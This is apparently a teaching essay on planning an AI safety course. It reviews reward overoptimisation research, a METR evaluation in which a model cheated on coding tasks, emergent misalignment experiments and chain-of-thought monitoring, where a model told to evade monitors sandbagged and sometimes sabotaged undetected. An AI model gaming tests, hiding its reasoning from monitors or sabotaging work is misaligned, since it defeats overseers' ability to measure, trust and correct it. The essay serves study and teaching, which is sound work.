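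Five out of nine is a poor estimate of how often real proxies fail, because the researchers deliberately chose faulty ones. The study also contains an apparent inconsistency that would suit a seminar discussion. Its summary table records no misalignment for an Atari proxy that underweights smooth movement, but the text reports that longer training on such a proxy eventually reduced the true reward. The table probably classifies proxies by the effect of network size rather than training time. A student who relied only on the table would conclude that this proxy was safe.

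In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied the reward models used in RLHF. Asking people to judge huge numbers of answers is expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the result with the gold model.

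They needed a measure of how far optimisation had changed the language model, and used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model $\pi_0$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\ln\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right]$$

It is 0 if the two models give the same probabilities and grows as they separate. For best-of-$n$ it is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 at $n = 1{,}000$. (This formula assumes that no two answers tie. The invented example has many ties, so there it gives only an upper limit.) With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the gold score followed these curves:

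$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, $\alpha$ is the early gain and $\beta$ is the strength of overoptimisation. Both curves rise and then fall, like true success in the invented example. The peak, where the derivative is zero, is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so optimisation could go further before it did harm. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested its predictions on new data up to $n = 60{,}000$.

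Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to answers unlike any the reward model saw in training. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may go on rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. Noise in the reward model cannot explain the fall. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, each extra point of proxy still adds half a point of true reward on average.

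The two studies seem to disagree about the effect of model size. Pan and colleagues found that larger agents often did worse on the true reward, while Gao and colleagues found that a language model with 6 billion parameters overoptimised about as much as one with 1.2 billion. One possible reason is that the larger traffic networks could carry out strategies that the smaller ones could not, whereas both language models could already write long answers. The language model comparison also covers only two sizes, and it uses a gold model in place of human judges, so it leaves out every case in which people themselves prefer a bad answer.

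Later work has supported the general shape of the reinforcement learning curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve also fits methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model, although a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well. Gao and colleagues saw better results with more preference data but found no clean formula for the effect, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats this as an open problem.

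### Newer evidence

By 2026, reward hacking had become a practical problem for people who measure what AI systems can do. METR (2026), which tests AI models independently, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated in METR's software tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

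The result depends almost entirely on how one scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Leaving out the attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust, and it adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Students should also know that OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's report, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

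This is strong evidence that a capable model will exploit a gap between a test score and the task it is meant to measure. It is weaker evidence about training, because the score was METR's proxy, which OpenAI may not have rewarded, and a model could learn to exploit such gaps in several ways.

A model that learns to hack its reward may also behave badly in other ways. Anthropic published a paper in November 2025 on misalignment arising from reward hacking in production training, and *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) examines the same problem. In the *Shallow Beliefs* experiments, misalignment rose clearly when a model began to hack its reward during training, and did not rise in runs where the model never learned to. This result alone shows only a correlation, because the runs with hacking may have differed in other ways.

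The experiments with prompts make a causal link more plausible. Models trained with instructions that presented hacking as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, ended up about as well behaved as models that had never hacked. So the harm seems to depend partly on what hacking means in the context where the model learns it. Teaching the same idea through made-up documents was less successful. The model said that hacking is compatible with good behaviour, even in a debate, but it still became misaligned. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) used a model with only 7 billion parameters and training data in which programs hard-coded the expected test answers, so students may be able to do parts of this research as a course project.

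### Reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation

In goal misgeneralisation, the training reward is correct but the system learns a different goal, which shows only in new situations. An invented pair of household robots illustrates the difference:

- The vacuum cleaner that tips out its dust to collect it again has a misspecified reward, and its behaviour earns a high score.
- Another robot earns a point for returning to its charger, which is exactly what its owner wants. In every training home the charger stands next to the fridge. In a new home the charger is in the hall, and the robot drives smoothly to the fridge and waits there. The reward is correct, and the robot's behaviour earns nothing.

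Students can usually tell reward misspecification from goal misgeneralisation by asking what score the training reward would give the bad behaviour. A high score points to misspecification, and a low score points to misgeneralisation if the system is competently pursuing the wrong goal. A robot that gets stuck on the hall carpet also scores low, but that is a failure of capability.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrated the effect with agents trained on a varied set of computer-generated games. The agents failed in slightly modified versions of the games. More diverse training reduced the problem, but it may not eliminate it. Suppose one training home in a thousand has its charger in the hall. A robot that always drives to the fridge loses only 0.1% of its average reward, so training has little effect on this behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization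 via Minimax Regret* (2025) considers training to minimise worst-case regret instead, where regret is the difference between the best possible return and the agent's return. The fridge robot has no regret in 999 homes and high regret in the other one, so a method that searches for high regret will concentrate on that home. In small grid worlds, such methods resisted goal misgeneralisation better than ordinary training on random environments, although they did not always find the policy that minimises worst-case regret.

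The vocabulary is likely to confuse students. *Reasoning & Reward Hacking* (2025), a lecture from a course on trustworthy AI, lists seven terms under "types of reward hacking", including reward tampering, specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation. Under the definitions used here, goal misgeneralisation is not reward hacking, because it does not raise the reward. It can occur even with a perfect reward function, as in the charger robot example, though students may think a better one would cure it.

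Students can also easily mistake "hackable" for a prediction that hacking will happen. The example of the robot whose reward for the kitchen is slightly too low is enough to correct this. They also tend to assume that every real failure must belong to one category. One disputed case is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, which competently answered questions its developers did not want it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) reports a conjecture that this was goal misgeneralisation rather than a misspecified reward. Checking this would require knowing how the reward model scored such answers. If it scored them highly, the conjecture is probably wrong.

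### Ordering the material

The notes for MS&E338, Stanford University's course on aligning superintelligence, have five parts: foundations of reinforcement learning, an interface between operator and agent, reward hacking, reward uncertainty, and reward learning. It makes sense to introduce the interface before reward hacking. In ordinary reinforcement learning the reward is part of the task, and misspecification only arises once a person has a goal and a machine acts on some signal of that goal.

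Putting uncertainty before learning also makes sense, because an agent that is sure of its reward has no reason to learn more about it. Van Roy illustrates this with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. A genie unsure about the wish could have asked whether the king meant food as well. MS&E338 draws on *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) and the paper by Skalse and colleagues.

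A spring 2026 lecture at the University of Illinois uses nearly the opposite order. It starts with what reinforcement learning is good for, moves on to reward hacking and to AI that lies and cheats, and ends with the mathematical models. This order is probably better for a class with mixed preparation, because students who have seen the traffic example will know what the theorem is about. The coding example could come between the two, since it requires no maths harder than powers of 0.95.

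### A two-hour exercise

In *Week 2* of an MIT student group's alignment programme, participants are expected to explain how an intended goal differs from the proxy used in training, and to judge how far methods such as RLHF close the gap. The following exercise serves both aims and needs one laptop for every two students, but no language model.

| Minutes | Task | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
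| 0–20 | Guess the best number of attempts in the coding example, then derive the formula | $0.95^n - 0.65^n$ |
| 20–45 | Simulate 10,000 trials for each of several values of $n$ and plot true success and test score | Success peaks near $n = 6$ at 0.66, while the score keeps rising |
| 45–60 | Lower the score of a gamed program from 1.0 to 0.85 | Success approaches 1 |
| 60–85 | Restore the score of 1.0 and add an audit that catches 90% of gamed programs and scores them 0 | Success peaks at 0.93 with 12 attempts, but is below 0.01 at $n = 1{,}000$ |
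| 85–120 | Score an invented test log with 9 honest successes, 5 cheats and 6 failures, then defend a choice of rule | 45%, 60% or 70%, depending on the rule |

The audit usually deserves the most discussion. It catches nine gamed programs in ten, but with enough attempts, one that it misses will win. The simulation also overstates how well the audit works, because the agent's behaviour never changes. If the developer trained the agent against the audit, the programs that slipped through would earn the reward, and the agent would learn to write more of them. METR has a similar worry about real models. It approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning, since this reduces the pressure on the model to hide its intentions. It also says that it could become more concerned if future models appeared to misbehave much less.

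## Choosing and ordering the other topics

Reward misspecification fills a week or two of a 13-week term, and there are far more topics than will fit in the remaining weeks. Harvard's 2025 course covered content policies, emotional reliance on chatbots and military uses of AI, but had no week on game theory or formal verification, both of which are on the Fields Institute's timetable.

### Seven candidates

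Learning from human preferences follows naturally from reward misspecification, because a reward model is itself a proxy. Developers use one because people find it easier to compare two answers than to write a formula for a good one. A class that already knows RLHF can go on to direct preference optimisation, which does without the reward model. If training maximises the reward $r$ minus a penalty of strength $\lambda$ for drifting from the original model $\pi_0$, the best policy $\pi$ satisfies

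$$r = \lambda \ln\frac{\pi}{\pi_0} + \text{constant}$$

for every answer to a given request. The preference formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels and the developer can fit the policy directly to people's choices. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), with its example of RLHF making real outcomes worse, would be a good recent reading. Students need probability and some reinforcement learning.

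Oversight becomes difficult when a system outperforms the people who check it. A reviewer who needs a week to read one program cannot rate 500 of them. One proposal is debate, in which two models argue and a person judges. Another is AI control, which limits the damage a model could do, since it may be working against its supervisors. A class could read *Ctrl-Z* (2025), on controlling AI agents by resampling. When a monitor flags an action, the system discards it and asks the model for another. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if new samples take little compute.

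For example, suppose a model attempts sabotage in 10% of its actions, and the monitor flags 80% of sabotage and 20% of harmless work. Sabotage then makes up 0.02/(0.02 + 0.72), or 2.7%, of the actions that get through, and each accepted action takes 1.35 samples on average. The calculation fails if the model attempts sabotage every time a particular opportunity comes up, since all the new samples will then be sabotage too. Students need to know conditional probability and, ideally, have some experience of running AI agents.

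The linear probe is the simplest interpretability method to teach. Students record a model's activations $h$, the numbers it computes at some layer, and fit a classifier $w \cdot h + b$ to predict a property, such as whether a sentence is true. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information. To find out whether the model uses it, students have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. A reply to Barak's *Call for suggestions* (2025) recommended a newer method by Braun and colleagues (2025), who look for mechanisms in a model's parameters instead of its activations. Students mainly need linear algebra and an open model whose activations they can read.

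Robustness research studies the worst input an attacker could find. For images, the attacker chooses a small change $\delta$ that maximises the loss $L(\theta, x+\delta)$, and for language models, the attacker searches for prompts that get past the safety training. Anyone who understands gradient descent can follow the basic method. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as significantly more robust to such jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and ran new automated attacks, but the overview gives no success rates. Students could read it beside *STACK* (2025), an attack from the UK's AI Security Institute, and discuss how well a defence's success against known attacks predicts its success against new ones.

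Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could do serious harm if someone wanted it to. Testers therefore try to get the best performance they can, and a failure is only weak evidence that the model lacks the capability. If a model fails all 30 attempts at an attack, its true success rate could still be nearly 10%, at the usual 95% confidence. OpenAI's overview is again a suitable reading, because it classifies Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI says Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Students need basic statistics for this topic, and the instructor needs help from someone who knows the field being tested.

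All such tests assume that a model behaves in use as it did when tested. In the discussion under his *Call for suggestions*, Barak treats whether a model can tell a test from real use and whether it acts differently as a result as separate questions. *LLMs Often Know When They're Being Evaluated* (2025) gives its answer to the first question in its title. A class could study the second question by giving a model the same task twice, once in an obvious test and once in a realistic setting. This topic requires some experience of designing evaluations.

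Governance needs the least mathematics and the most context. Its core idea is that someone other than the developer may have to set and check the limits. Students could read the same OpenAI overview with this in mind, since OpenAI itself set the Critical threshold, judged that Astra had crossed it, and released the model with safeguards of its own design. They could then list which of those steps an outsider could verify.

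### Four tests for a topic

A department can first ask whether a topic's ideas will outlast current models. Barak's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* recommends asking whether each safety method works better or worse as AI systems grow. The question is also useful for instructors, because a method that works only on small models may be obsolete before the students graduate.

The second test is whether students can check a topic's claims. Roy Rinberg, in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, writes that many papers in the field amount to "we tried a thing and it worked", and he sees a role for universities in finding out when such results fail to hold. A topic suits this work much better if the models are open and the experiment costs tens of dollars.

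The third test, what a topic depends on, largely determines when to teach it. Students cannot judge whether a model hides its reasoning until they know why training might reward hiding it.

Finally, a new topic displaces something, and the loss can be hard to see. If an instructor adds papers to the reading list instead of removing a week of other material, students may read everything less carefully. In course evaluations collected by Harvard (2025), one student wrote that with 150 or more pages of reading, people start skimming early.

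A topic doesn't have to pass every test to be included. For example, students can check very little of what they are taught about governance for themselves, but without it they may never learn who acts on the results of an evaluation.

### Two hard cases

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a second system checks this text for signs of misbehaviour. Models that exploit a faulty reward have written phrases like "Let's hack", which are easy for a monitor to detect.

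Korbak and colleagues explain why the method could work even on a model that would hide its plans if it could. In a Transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models, information passes upwards through the layers. It can return to the lower layers only when the model writes a token and takes it back as input. A model with 100 layers can therefore do at most about 100 steps in a row before it writes a token. Writing 1,000 tokens raises that limit to about 100,000, so a long enough chain of reasoning has to pass through the text. People can usually read that text because the model first learned to write from human language.

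Korbak and colleagues acknowledge gaps in this argument. Some harmful actions may need little reasoning, and the written reasoning may leave out the incriminating part. A change in the model's design can also damage the method, and so can training, for instance if the developer rewards reasoning that looks harmless.

Two of these worries soon became topical. In March 2026, OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. By September, OpenAI reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in a code, and thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning.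 Most of the findings come from tests that instructed Astra to evade monitoring, so they show what it can do but not how often it would try without being told to.

The other worry is that a model's design can keep more of its reasoning out of the text. A looped Transformer does this by passing information through the same layers several times before it writes a token. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts who were alarmed by OpenAI's use of the technique, mainly because other companies might take it further. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard. Both men had signed the 2025 paper.

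The technique itself does badly on the first test, because a lecture that recommended it as a dependable safeguard in March would have needed rewriting by September. The argument about when it works has held up much better, because it covered both problems in advance. It also does well on the second test. Students can take an open model, change one step of its reasoning and see whether the answer changes, though they cannot repeat the tests that used OpenAI's internal monitors. The topic depends on lectures about training and reward hacking. It deserves one week, and the instructor should teach the conditions under which the technique works before the news.

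Benchmark results are harder to justify including because they date quickly. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, a figure from a syllabus finished in early July will be too low by a factor of 2.4 in early December. Forecasts can date just as badly. Barak notes that Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, had put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at under 8%. Barak also suggests that benchmarks become outdated because researchers usually manage to improve on an objective once they can measure it.

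The methods behind the scores stay useful longer than the scores themselves. The standard error of a score $p$ on $n$ questions is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, or 4 percentage points for a score of 80% on 100 questions, so another model that scores 84% may be no better. If four of the 100 answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 96%. Teachers can use METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol to teach a similar lesson about scoring rules. Students can check all of this with a small open model and a spreadsheet.

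A course should therefore include benchmark design and leave out league tables. Instructors should date any score they put on a slide and look up the score again before each class. The week on benchmark design needs only elementary statistics, and it replaces a tour of current models that students could find online.

### A survey or a deep course

Barak chose to teach his Harvard class as a survey. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025), he calls it a "tasting menu" and admits that many of its topics deserve courses of their own. He had planned for 80% of the course to be technical, but a few weeks into the term he worried about the balance, fearing that students learn less when lectures become too philosophical and they get too little practice.

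The replies to Barak's call for ideas show why survey courses grow, since people suggested reasonable additions but nobody proposed a topic to drop. One commenter, who disclosed working at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wanted a fairly large part of the course to cover scheming, in which a model pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. Others asked for more on how quickly AI progress might accelerate, or on the theory of agents that reason about agents smarter than themselves. Barak turned down the theory because he wanted a very empirical course. A lecturer who teaches AI safety to philosophers contributed eight works on law.

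A commenter proposed teaching barriers, which are arguments that rule out a whole class of solutions, as some theorems do for attempts on the P versus NP problem. For example, if people get only one chance to build a safe superhuman system, any method that requires watching such a system first will fail. These arguments are much less precise than theorems, as the commenter conceded, and they depend on disputed assumptions. Teaching them would still save time, because a student who has understood one can use it to judge several proposals.

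Harvard's students liked the breadth, but several asked for more technical depth. Rinberg reports similar answers to a separate questionnaire, including requests for more interpretability. These students had applied for a place and completed a replication before the course, so a less prepared class might well prefer the broad survey as it was.

An older survey, "Intro to ML Safety", was more selective. Dan Hendrycks designed it at the Center for AI Safety for people who already knew machine learning. *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* explains that it excluded areas with no empirical machine-learning component. It had seven parts: background, hazard analysis, robustness, monitoring, alignment, systemic safety and existential risk. A formula connected several of them:

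$$\text{risk} = \text{vulnerability} \times \text{exposure} \times \text{hazard}$$

Robustness was meant to reduce vulnerability, monitoring to reduce exposure, and alignment to reduce the hazard itself. Systemic safety covered factors surrounding the AI system, such as safety culture and defence against cyberattacks.

*My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* is a detailed review by an oil and gas engineer who had no working experience in machine learning. The engineer liked the structure but found the categories fuzzy, and was unsure, for example, why alignment needs a separate heading if a model's goals stay robust in new situations. The field's definitions do distinguish the two, since a model can robustly pursue a badly chosen goal. The engineer also objected that many techniques were specific to image classifiers, that the course didn't explain how they would carry over to much more powerful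 systems, and that the section on existential risk offered no concrete threat models. Thomas Woodside, who helped create the course, agreed that methods such as rotating training images do not scale directly, though he thought they gave some insight into what general robustness requires.

The engineer had watched the videos but only browsed the review questions, so the post is better evidence of how the course came across than of its technical quality. The complaint about image classifiers looks right, since Harvard's 2025 lecture on robustness was mostly about jailbreaks and prompt injection. The engineer's doubt that cyberdefence belonged in the course at all looks weaker, because by 2026 cybersecurity was the first item in OpenAI's safety overview. The omission of threat models may have been partly deliberate, since the announcement says that existing materials assumed too much openness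 to existential risk.

The review's most useful criticism for anyone planning a survey course is that the course introduced STAMP, a method for analysing accidents in complex systems, and never used it again. A survey can avoid this by returning to one system throughout, for example by asking each week what the new method would reveal about the same customer-service chatbot.

At the other extreme, UMass Amherst's *Computer Science 690S* (2026) spends a term on learning from human demonstrations, preferences and other feedback. Princeton's COS 598A falls between the two, with broad weekly topics and debates of 30 to 45 minutes on one or two papers. The choice between breadth and depth, like the scope of a course, depends largely on what else the university teaches. A department's only AI safety course could be a survey with two or three topics taught in depth, because few students will know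 in advance which topic they need.

### Capabilities first or risks first

Several courses begin with what AI systems can do. The Fields Institute spends its first week on capability trajectories, on the grounds that the risks of AI depend on its capabilities. MAIA covers trends and timelines after an introduction to machine learning, and reaches threat models only after two sessions on alignment. Barak (2026) moved further in this direction for the second Harvard course. After the introduction, its lectures cover cyber capabilities, model training, self-improving AI and economics, and reach reward hacking and alignment only in the sixth lecture.

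Wang's *Safety in Generative AI* (2025) also starts with the technology, but its first part explains how the models work. Lectures on how training works prepare students for nearly everything that follows, whereas a forecast of AI progress helps with very little of the technical material and soon goes out of date. Some students also find forecasts unconvincing. One Harvard student wrote that the 2025 lectures, especially those on societal impacts, could feel very speculative.

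Stanford's CS120 instead begins with a class on what "safe AI" means. The main advantage of this order is that students know what to look for when they study a capability. Whether a high score in chemistry is worrying depends on what someone would need in order to cause harm, which a threat model describes. The drawback is that early lectures on risk can sound speculative to students who have not yet seen how a model goes wrong.

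These arguments come from syllabi, and nobody seems to have taught both orders to similar classes and compared the results. A sensible compromise is to start with one real failure, cover training next, and leave capability evaluations until students can criticise a test.

### An illustrative 13-week plan

This plan assumes one long meeting a week and students who have taken a first course in machine learning.

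| Week | Topic | Why here | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One real failure and its threat model | Gives a reason for the technical weeks | Forecasts of when AGI will arrive |
| 2 | How language models learn | Nearly every later week uses it | Image generators, learning theory |
| 3 | Reward misspecification | Needs the reinforcement learning from week 2 | Full proof of the hackability theorem |
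| 4 | Learning from human preferences | Tries to repair the faults found in week 3 | Learning from demonstrations |
| 5 | Robustness and attacks | Lets students break a model early, before they choose projects | Formal guarantees |
| 6 | Designing evaluations and benchmarks | Students need it to judge capability claims | League tables |
| 7 | Dangerous capabilities, with cybersecurity as the example | Applies week 6 where errors are costly | Biology, persuasion |
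| 8 | Models that behave differently when tested | Questions an assumption of weeks 6 and 7 | Whether models have real intentions |
| 9 | Chain-of-thought monitoring | Offers a partial answer to week 8 | Surveys of new model designs |
| 10 | Interpretability, through linear probes | Looks for what the written reasoning omits | Methods that analyse parameters |
| 11 | Oversight of stronger systems | Combines the monitors from weeks 9 and 10 | Theory of idealised agents |
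| 12 | Governance | Students now know what evidence a rule can demand | Economics, military uses |
| 13 | Project presentations | Projects need the whole term | A lecture on possible futures |

The schedule's weakest point is probably that interpretability, a popular topic, comes in week 10, which leaves a student who first meets it then only three weeks to do a project on it. The instructor could release the probe exercise in week 5 for anyone who wants to start early. Week 5 could move almost anywhere after week 2, but weeks 6 to 9 should stay in order. At a university with a good course on AI governance, week 12 could become a second week of interpretability, in which students change the activations they probed and find out whether the model was using them.

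## Theory, experiments and engineering practice

An instructor could teach most weeks of this plan through theory, experiments or engineering. In week 11, on oversight, students might prove when a machine should let its owner switch it off, measure how often a monitor misses sabotage, or decide which permissions to give a customer-service agent. The phrase "theory and practice" obscures the difference between running an experiment and engineering a product, which are both practical but need different skills.

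| Competence | What students learn | What it leaves out | Whom it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving things about idealised agents | Stating assumptions exactly and finding out which ones a conclusion needs | Whether any real system meets the assumptions | Students with strong mathematics, mostly doctoral |
| Running experiments on real models | Building controls, measuring behaviour, judging how far a result extends | What to do about a failure in a working product | Doctoral students, and master's students who want research jobs |
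| Engineering a deployed system | Foreseeing failures and limiting the damage | Why models behave as they do | Master's students heading for industry, working engineers |

### What a proof can teach

The off-switch game, from the 2017 paper that Stanford's MS&E338 draws on, takes about ten minutes on a blackboard. A robot is considering an action, but it does not know the action's value $U$ to its owner. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or ask the owner, who knows $U$ and allows the action only if $U$ is positive. Asking is never worse than the better of the other two options, because

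$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

Suppose $U$ is 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is then worth 4 on average, and asking is worth 8. Students can then drop the assumption that the owner always answers correctly. If the owner answers wrongly a fraction $e$ of the time, asking is worth $8 - 12e$, so the robot should act without asking when $e$ exceeds one third.

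The proof doesn't tell students whether a language model weighs up expected values at all, which they could only learn by testing one.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that narrow training can make a model broadly malicious, an effect they named emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the training data as 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security hole. After fine-tuning on these examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and talked about harming people and taking over the world. A control model trained on secure code did not give such answers.

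The size of the effect depends on the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the well-known figure of about 20% misaligned answers comes from eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. The rate was 6% on the 48 questions fixed in advance.

Turner and colleagues (2025) produced a version for smaller models, replacing insecure code with bad advice on medicine, risky investments and extreme sports. The medical dataset has 7,049 examples, each paired with an example of good advice (*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, 2026). *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that these datasets produce more misalignment and more coherent answers than insecure code does. Harvard based its entrance assignment on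 this version and refunded up to $40 of each applicant's computing costs (*AI Safety Course Intro Blog*).

A class could run the experiment in two laboratory sessions, with the training in between:

1. Each pair of students chooses its test questions and writes down the share of malicious answers it expects.
2. The students fine-tune one copy of a small chat model on the bad medical advice and another on the good advice, with identical settings. They repeat both runs with a second random seed.
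3. They ask the original model and every copy the same questions, say 50 times each.
4. Another model scores each answer for malice and for coherence. The students also label 100 answers by hand, without knowing which model wrote them.
5. They report the difference between the bad-advice and good-advice models for each question.
6. They change one thing and run the experiment again.

Fine-tuning is cheap because students don't have to adjust every parameter. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes each large matrix $W$ in the model and learns a small correction to it:

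$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. At rank $r = 32$, the thin matrices $B$ and $A$ together hold 262,144, or 1.6% as many. Schreiber and Goldstein used this rank with $\alpha = 64$, as in the original study.

The computing time is also modest. If the medical examples average 150 tokens, the set has about a million tokens. Training takes very roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so one pass with a 7-billion-parameter model needs about $4.4\times10^{16}$ operations, or seven minutes on a processor that sustains $10^{14}$ operations a second. Real runs are slower, and scoring thousands of answers with a commercial model may well cost more than the training. Memory is a harder limit. At two bytes per parameter, the 7-billion-parameter model needs 14 GB and fits on one rented graphics card, while a 671-billion-parameter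 model needs more than 1,300 GB.

### How the experiment goes wrong

A class that copies the original design on a small model will probably find no misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein trained twelve open models on insecure code, and only two, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, became misaligned with both random seeds. Three more, including Llama-3.1-70B, became misaligned with only one seed, so a group that trains once could report either result.

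Training on bad medical advice misaligned all twelve models, which makes it the obvious choice for teaching, but it is weaker evidence that misalignment generalises surprisingly far. The study's test questions were about harm and safety, and a model that has learned to be reckless about patients can do badly on them without having generalised much. Only seven of the twelve models also became less truthful on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. Students should therefore include test questions on subjects far from health.

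The choice of model can also distort the measurement. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* used general-purpose models because the version specialised for programming tended to answer ordinary questions in code. Wang and colleagues' scoring does not count code as misaligned, so a model that answers in code looks safer than it is. Fine-tuned models can also produce nonsense, which a careless judge may score as malicious. Wang and colleagues replaced incoherent answers with new samples and read some of the high-scoring answers themselves.

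The judge is only moderately reliable. Li and colleagues labelled 200 answers by hand and found a correlation of about 0.6 between their labels and the judge's, which they take as evidence that the judge works. It seems good enough for comparing averages over hundreds of answers, but not for deciding whether a single answer is malicious. Averages can also mislead. If one question out of eight always gets a malicious answer and the others never do, the overall rate is 12.5%, which suggests a much broader problem.

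For the last step, students can choose a variation from published work and compare their result with the published one. Li and colleagues changed the format of training data but kept the content. In one set, for example, a statement that the model loves out-of-tune recorder solos appears first in conversation and then as the output of a Python function. Moving advice into code, or insecure code into advice, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to restore alignment in a model trained on insecure code.

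Schreiber and Goldstein tried stopping the training early. With insecure code, models had learned 93% of the task on average before they became misaligned, and the researchers conclude that the problem is preventable. Students should question this. A "safe" stopping point in the study is the last one with no statistically significant harm, and a test can miss harm that is really there. With medical data, moreover, early stopping never avoided misalignment while keeping 90% of the task. (A careful reader can also catch a slip: the text counts six models that never showed the effect, but the table lists seven, and only seven makes the total twelve.)

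Researchers still disagree about the cause. Wang and colleagues found a feature inside GPT-4o that they call a toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models less so. Li and colleagues reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. In their experiments, misalignment was strongest on questions that the original model represents much like the training data, and models only told to act evil did not show this pattern. Both findings could be right, since a persona feature might be more active on questions close to the training data. A class with access to an open model's activations could test this.

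### Hazard analysis

Someone who builds a product around a model needs other skills, because a system can cause harm even when every part of it works. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of a car ferry service in Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device worked as its designers intended, but it disabled them when the ferries moved, and the cars were stuck on board until enough tow trucks arrived.

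System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is a method for finding such problems in advance. It builds on STAMP, the accident model that appeared briefly in the "Intro to ML Safety" course. The analyst works through four steps:

1. List the losses that the people involved would find unacceptable, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will cause a loss in the worst circumstances. Turning each hazard round gives a constraint that the system must satisfy.
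2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to what, and what feedback comes back.
3. Find the commands that could lead to a hazard.
4. Write scenarios that explain how each of those commands could come about.

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison, STPA found all the problems that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. An instructor should present this as the view of STPA's advocates, because Leveson developed the method and their handbook gives no details of the comparisons. According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), the use of STPA on the most advanced AI is recent.

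### The refund agent

Suppose an online shop wants an AI agent to read customers' emails, look up their orders, issue refunds and reply. The system under analysis is the whole refund service, which includes the agent, the payment software and the staff. The shop and its customers could suffer three main losses:

- L-1: The shop loses money.
- L-2: Customers lose money that the shop owes them.
- L-3: Customers lose their privacy.

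The hazards, with the losses they lead to, are:

- H-1: The refund service has paid more on an order than the shop owes [L-1].
- H-2: The refund service has not paid a valid claim by the promised date [L-2].
- H-3: The refund service has sent a customer's details to someone with no right to them [L-3].

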